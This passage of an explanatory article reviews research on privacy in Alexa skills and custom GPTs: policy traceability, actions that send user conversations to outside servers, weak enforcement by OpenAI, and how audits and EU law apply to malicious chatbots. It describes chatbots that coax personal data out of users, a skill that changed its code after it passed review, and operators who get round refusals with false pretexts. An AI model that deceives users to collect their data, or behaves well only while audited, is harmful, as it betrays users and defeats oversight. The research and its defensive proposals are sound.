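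In *SkillVet*, Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2021) compared the data that skills requested with the data their privacy policies disclosed, and called the match between the two traceability. A skill named Aircraft Radar asked for the user's address, and its policy explained that it used the address to find nearby aircraft, so its traceability was complete. It would have been partial if the policy had mentioned only a postcode or "personally identifiable information" in general, and broken if the policy had been missing, had sat behind a dead link or had never mentioned the address.

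In July 2020 the team, which included Such, found 112,029 different skills in 11 national stores. Only 2.3% requested any permission. Of the 1,758 that did in the English-language stores, 57% had complete traceability, 18% partial and 25% broken. The study's headline figure, that 43% followed bad privacy practices, therefore applies to a small minority of skills. It also measures paperwork, and a dead link may be simple neglect. Some cases are harder to excuse. A skill called A Sales Guy, which offered information about a salesman, requested personal details such as the user's phone number and email address. In the children's category, 10 of the 12 skills had broken traceability.

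An independent team at NC State found a lower figure. According to *Study Reveals Extent of Privacy Vulnerabilities With Amazon's Alexa*, 23.3% of 1,146 skills that requested data had policies that were missing, misleading or incomplete. Both teams found a problem, but its measured size evidently depends on which skills a team samples and how strictly it reads their policies. The NC State researchers also tested Amazon's checks directly. They published a skill, waited for Amazon to approve it, and then changed its code to ask users for more information, which they could do because a skill can run on its developer's own server. Amazon also did not verify developers' names, so a fraudster could have published a skill under a trusted company's name.

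### Did reporting the problems help?

From August 2020, Such's group reported 675 skills to Amazon and to the developers it could contact. Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Alexa Skill Privacy Practices across Three Years*, found that 356 of them later posed no threat. Of these, 252 now had a policy that covered the data, 40 had stopped requesting permissions, and 64 had disappeared, so they can't be counted as fixed. Meanwhile, 99 skills went from having partial policies to broken ones.

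It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the reports. About 45% of the reported skills with broken traceability stopped being a problem, but so did about 46% of all skills with broken traceability in the 2020 sample, a group that probably includes most of the reported ones. Amazon may have acted more widely because of the reports, or it may have been tightening its checks anyway.

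Either way, the store improved. The share of permission-requesting skills with partial or broken traceability fell from 51% in 2020 to 36% in 2021. (The 51% is for the same month as *SkillVet*'s 43%, which is another reason to trust the trend more than any single figure.)

The permission system has a gap, though, because a skill needs permission to take a name from the user's account but not to ask the user for it. Edu and colleagues built a program that held conversations with about 35,000 American skills, and found 65 that requested personal information this way. Most requested only a name, but one that gave Formula 1 news responded to a question about a driver's qualifying position by asking for the user's address. Of the 65 skills, 37 had broken traceability, and 29 of those had no privacy policy. Another skill in the study had a policy link that led to a pornographic site.

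Sixty-five skills out of 35,000 is very few, and the program could not explore every conversation. Still, Amazon's checks seem to have worked best where data passed through a channel that Amazon controlled, and a malicious chatbot can question its user without one.

### What changes with custom GPTs

Like Amazon's store for Alexa skills, OpenAI's store for custom GPTs offered applications that outsiders wrote and the platform reviewed, and users could easily think they were dealing only with the platform. But a skill's developer had to plan its questions, whereas an LLM generates new ones to suit the conversation. A test that finds every scripted question in a skill may therefore miss questions that an LLM generates late in a conversation.

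In one respect OpenAI is better placed than Amazon was, because it can read the instructions of every custom GPT in its store.

Where the data goes depends on how the creator has set up the custom GPT. Ma, Maidhof and colleagues (2025) explain in *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators* that with a basic one, which has only instructions and perhaps some uploaded files, the creator sees the number of conversations and the average rating but none of what people type. Creators can also add "actions", which send information to outside services, possibly including part or all of a conversation. The user can allow an action once, allow it always, or decline.

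A malicious creator could therefore tell a basic custom GPT to ask users for private information but would never receive the answers. To collect them, the creator would need an action or another way to send them out, such as a link to an outside site, so the connection to the outside service is a natural place for a check.

Such and his co-authors interviewed 23 people for this study in June and July 2024, ranging from ordinary users to professional creators. Ma and colleagues note that some users misunderstood the data flows and believed that the creator of a basic custom GPT could read their chats. The creators' accounts mostly show inexperience. One man copied the standard privacy policy of a plugin he used to earn money. Another didn't learn that he needed a policy until he was building his custom GPT, struggled with the results of an online search, and had ChatGPT write one. A third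 said that part-time developers like himself might not know much about data protection and could leak data by accident.

### What custom GPTs sent out

In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (2026), Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, again including Such, then applied the traceability method to custom GPTs. They started with 343,122 GPTs, kept the 5,286 that had actions with readable specifications, and trained a model to classify the 44,102 pieces of information these GPTs could send out.

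| Applications | Number | Complete | Partial | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa skills requesting permissions, 2020 (*SkillVet*) | 1,758 | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Alexa skills requesting permissions, 2021 | 1,849 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Alexa skills asking in conversation, 2021 | 65 | 38% | 5% | 57% |
| Custom GPTs with actions, 2024 | 5,286 | 15% | 43% | 38% |

The remaining custom GPTs had policies in languages the software couldn't read.

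Even the 15% figure overstates disclosure, because 753 of the 792 custom GPTs with complete traceability sent no personal data and so had nothing to disclose. Only 39 sent personal data and disclosed all of it.

The comparison with Alexa is rough, though, because the team used a much longer list of data types for custom GPTs. About 35% of the items counted as personal or sensitive, but a third of those were web addresses or the user's language, which are often harmless. Another third were more worrying, because they were fields that could capture the user's whole message or conversation. The team counted 1,831 custom GPTs that did this, and only 0.5% of them disclosed it in their policies.

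One creator requested the user's original words, with an instruction to replace sensitive details, such as names, with asterisks. The researchers built a similar action that sent data to their own server, and the message arrived with nothing removed. More reassuringly, a weather action in the same test received only the location the user had typed, with no hidden location data.

Like the Alexa studies, this one can't distinguish careless creators from malicious ones. A malicious creator could score well by writing a thorough policy, even if nobody reads it.

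### Whether OpenAI enforced its own rules

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), with Such as last author, tested whether 782 custom GPTs followed OpenAI's usage policies. They searched OpenAI's GPT Store for romantic, academic and cybersecurity GPTs and sent each one five direct requests that invited it to break a rule. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies, and its judgments closely matched a human's on a sample of 40.

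Overall, 58.7% of the custom GPTs tested broke a rule at least once. The rate was 98% for the romantic group, about two-thirds for the academic group and 7.4% for the cybersecurity group, which was the only one tested on privacy. The privacy rule protected people other than the user, and a typical request was for help monitoring someone's online activity without their consent. The results don't show how many custom GPTs try to extract secrets from their own users, so the 58.7% figure doesn't support Such's warning about malicious chatbots.

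The study is more useful as evidence about enforcement. OpenAI banned custom GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, yet a search for "girlfriend" returned many of them. When the researchers reported the violations, OpenAI thanked them after five days and pointed them to a public form for reporting each custom GPT separately, which was impractical for hundreds. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs were no longer available.

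When Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, the verdict was the same in about 93% of cases, so creators were not the main cause of the violations. A student could have got a forbidden essay from ordinary ChatGPT, for example. They conclude that providers should fix the underlying model as well as police the people who customise it.

OpenAI says on its help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* that builders cannot view individual conversations, and that ChatGPT may ask for the user's approval before it sends anything to an outside service. But OpenAI "does not audit or control how those services use or store your data", and advises people to use only services they trust. This is candid, but it leaves users to decide which services to trust when they can't see much of what those services do with their data.

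OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. People with personal accounts can no longer create them, and the standard retirement date for customers on its Enterprise plan is 11 December 2026. The plugins replacing them also combine instructions with connections to outside apps, so the same questions will apply. Posts from October 2026 on OpenAI's community forum mention rejected plugins and requests for verified identity. These posts suggest stricter checks than before, but forum complaints are weak evidence of how OpenAI's review works.

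### Who has called for what

In the King's College London release, Seymour called for early audits, tighter rules, more transparency from regulators and platforms, and more help for people to spot signs that a conversation has a hidden purpose. Such himself does not seem to have publicly called for any particular law or rule.

He has, however, co-written several more detailed proposals. Carrillo and colleagues want platforms to show users exactly what an action is about to send and let them edit it. They also want platforms to compare privacy policies with data flows before publishing an application, and regulators to spell out the separate duties of model providers, platforms, creators and users. In the 2022 Alexa study, Edu and colleagues asked Amazon to verify developers' identities.

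The preview is probably the most useful of these, because it would work even if the privacy policy were false. Someone who asked for honeymoon advice and saw that their wedding date and their mother's objections were about to go to an unknown server would have a good reason to stop. But anyone who had clicked "always allow" out of habit would presumably never see the preview.

Early audits have a different weakness, which is that a malicious operator can behave well until the audit is over. The North Carolina team showed this by changing its skill after approval. Platforms would therefore have to repeat their checks, at least whenever the instructions or connections change. Cost is a minor obstacle, since Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 testing all 782 custom GPTs, or just over a cent each. They estimated that five minutes of a human reviewer's time would cost about a hundred times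 as much per chatbot.

What an audit looks for matters more. The reciprocal chatbot's questions would seem normal in a legitimate companion app, so an auditor who sees only the conversation may be unable to tell the two apart. A platform that can also read the chatbot's instructions and see where users' answers are sent is much more likely to spot the difference.

Regulators can already use one of the group's tools, SkillVet, which the researchers turned into a public website with funding from Britain's ICO. A user pastes in a privacy policy, and the site lists the kinds of data the policy covers. SAIS, the research project behind the tool, recommends it to users, developers and regulators in its post *Improving transparency in AI Assistants*. The tool can save regulators a lot of reading. But it analyses English policies written for Alexa skills, and no analysis of a policy can reveal what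 a chatbot asks for in conversation.

### What the law already covers

Most malicious chatbots like those in the trial would already be illegal in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who collects personal data to tell people who is collecting it and why, and to collect only what that purpose requires. Data about health, religion, sexuality and political opinions has extra protection. A chatbot that promises confidentiality while secretly compiling a file on its user breaks the disclosure rule. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but that exemption is very unlikely to cover fraud.

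Tighter rules would therefore do little to stop fraudsters, who already break the law. The careless majority could benefit more from clearer rules. The man who asked ChatGPT for a privacy policy, for example, was trying to comply. Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for it, so a hobbyist who connects a custom GPT to a server may take on legal duties without realising it.

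The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions, but only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that coaxed out the answers to someone's bank security questions might well qualify, but one that used the same tricks to collect ages and hobbies for advertising probably would not. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, which would not have helped the participants in the trial because they knew from the start.

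### Operators outside any platform

Audits may miss the people Such warns about, because an operator who downloads a model doesn't have to release a chatbot through a store. Training the model to refuse doesn't solve this either, since the operator can get around refusals with a false pretext.

A malicious chatbot can collect personal data only if people talk to it. To reach many people, its operator will usually need an app store, advertising, a social network or a companion platform. The companies that run these services can require operators to verify their identity and can remove an application caught collecting data. Regulators can also test any chatbot the public can use. The method that Rodriguez and colleagues developed requires only sending messages and reading replies, without access to the model or its instructions. An auditor could pose as an ordinary user, chat about holidays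 or work, and count how often the chatbot turned the conversation to personal matters.

This would catch the direct chatbot quickly and the reciprocal one less reliably. It would miss an operator who sends a private link to a few chosen victims. The police may act too late to help those victims, and the warning signs that Seymour wants people to learn may be too subtle for them to notice. Caution that doesn't depend on recognising a malicious chatbot is more likely to help. One participant in the custom GPT interviews followed the rule of never saying anything you wouldn't want to see in the newspaper, which he credited to grandmothers.
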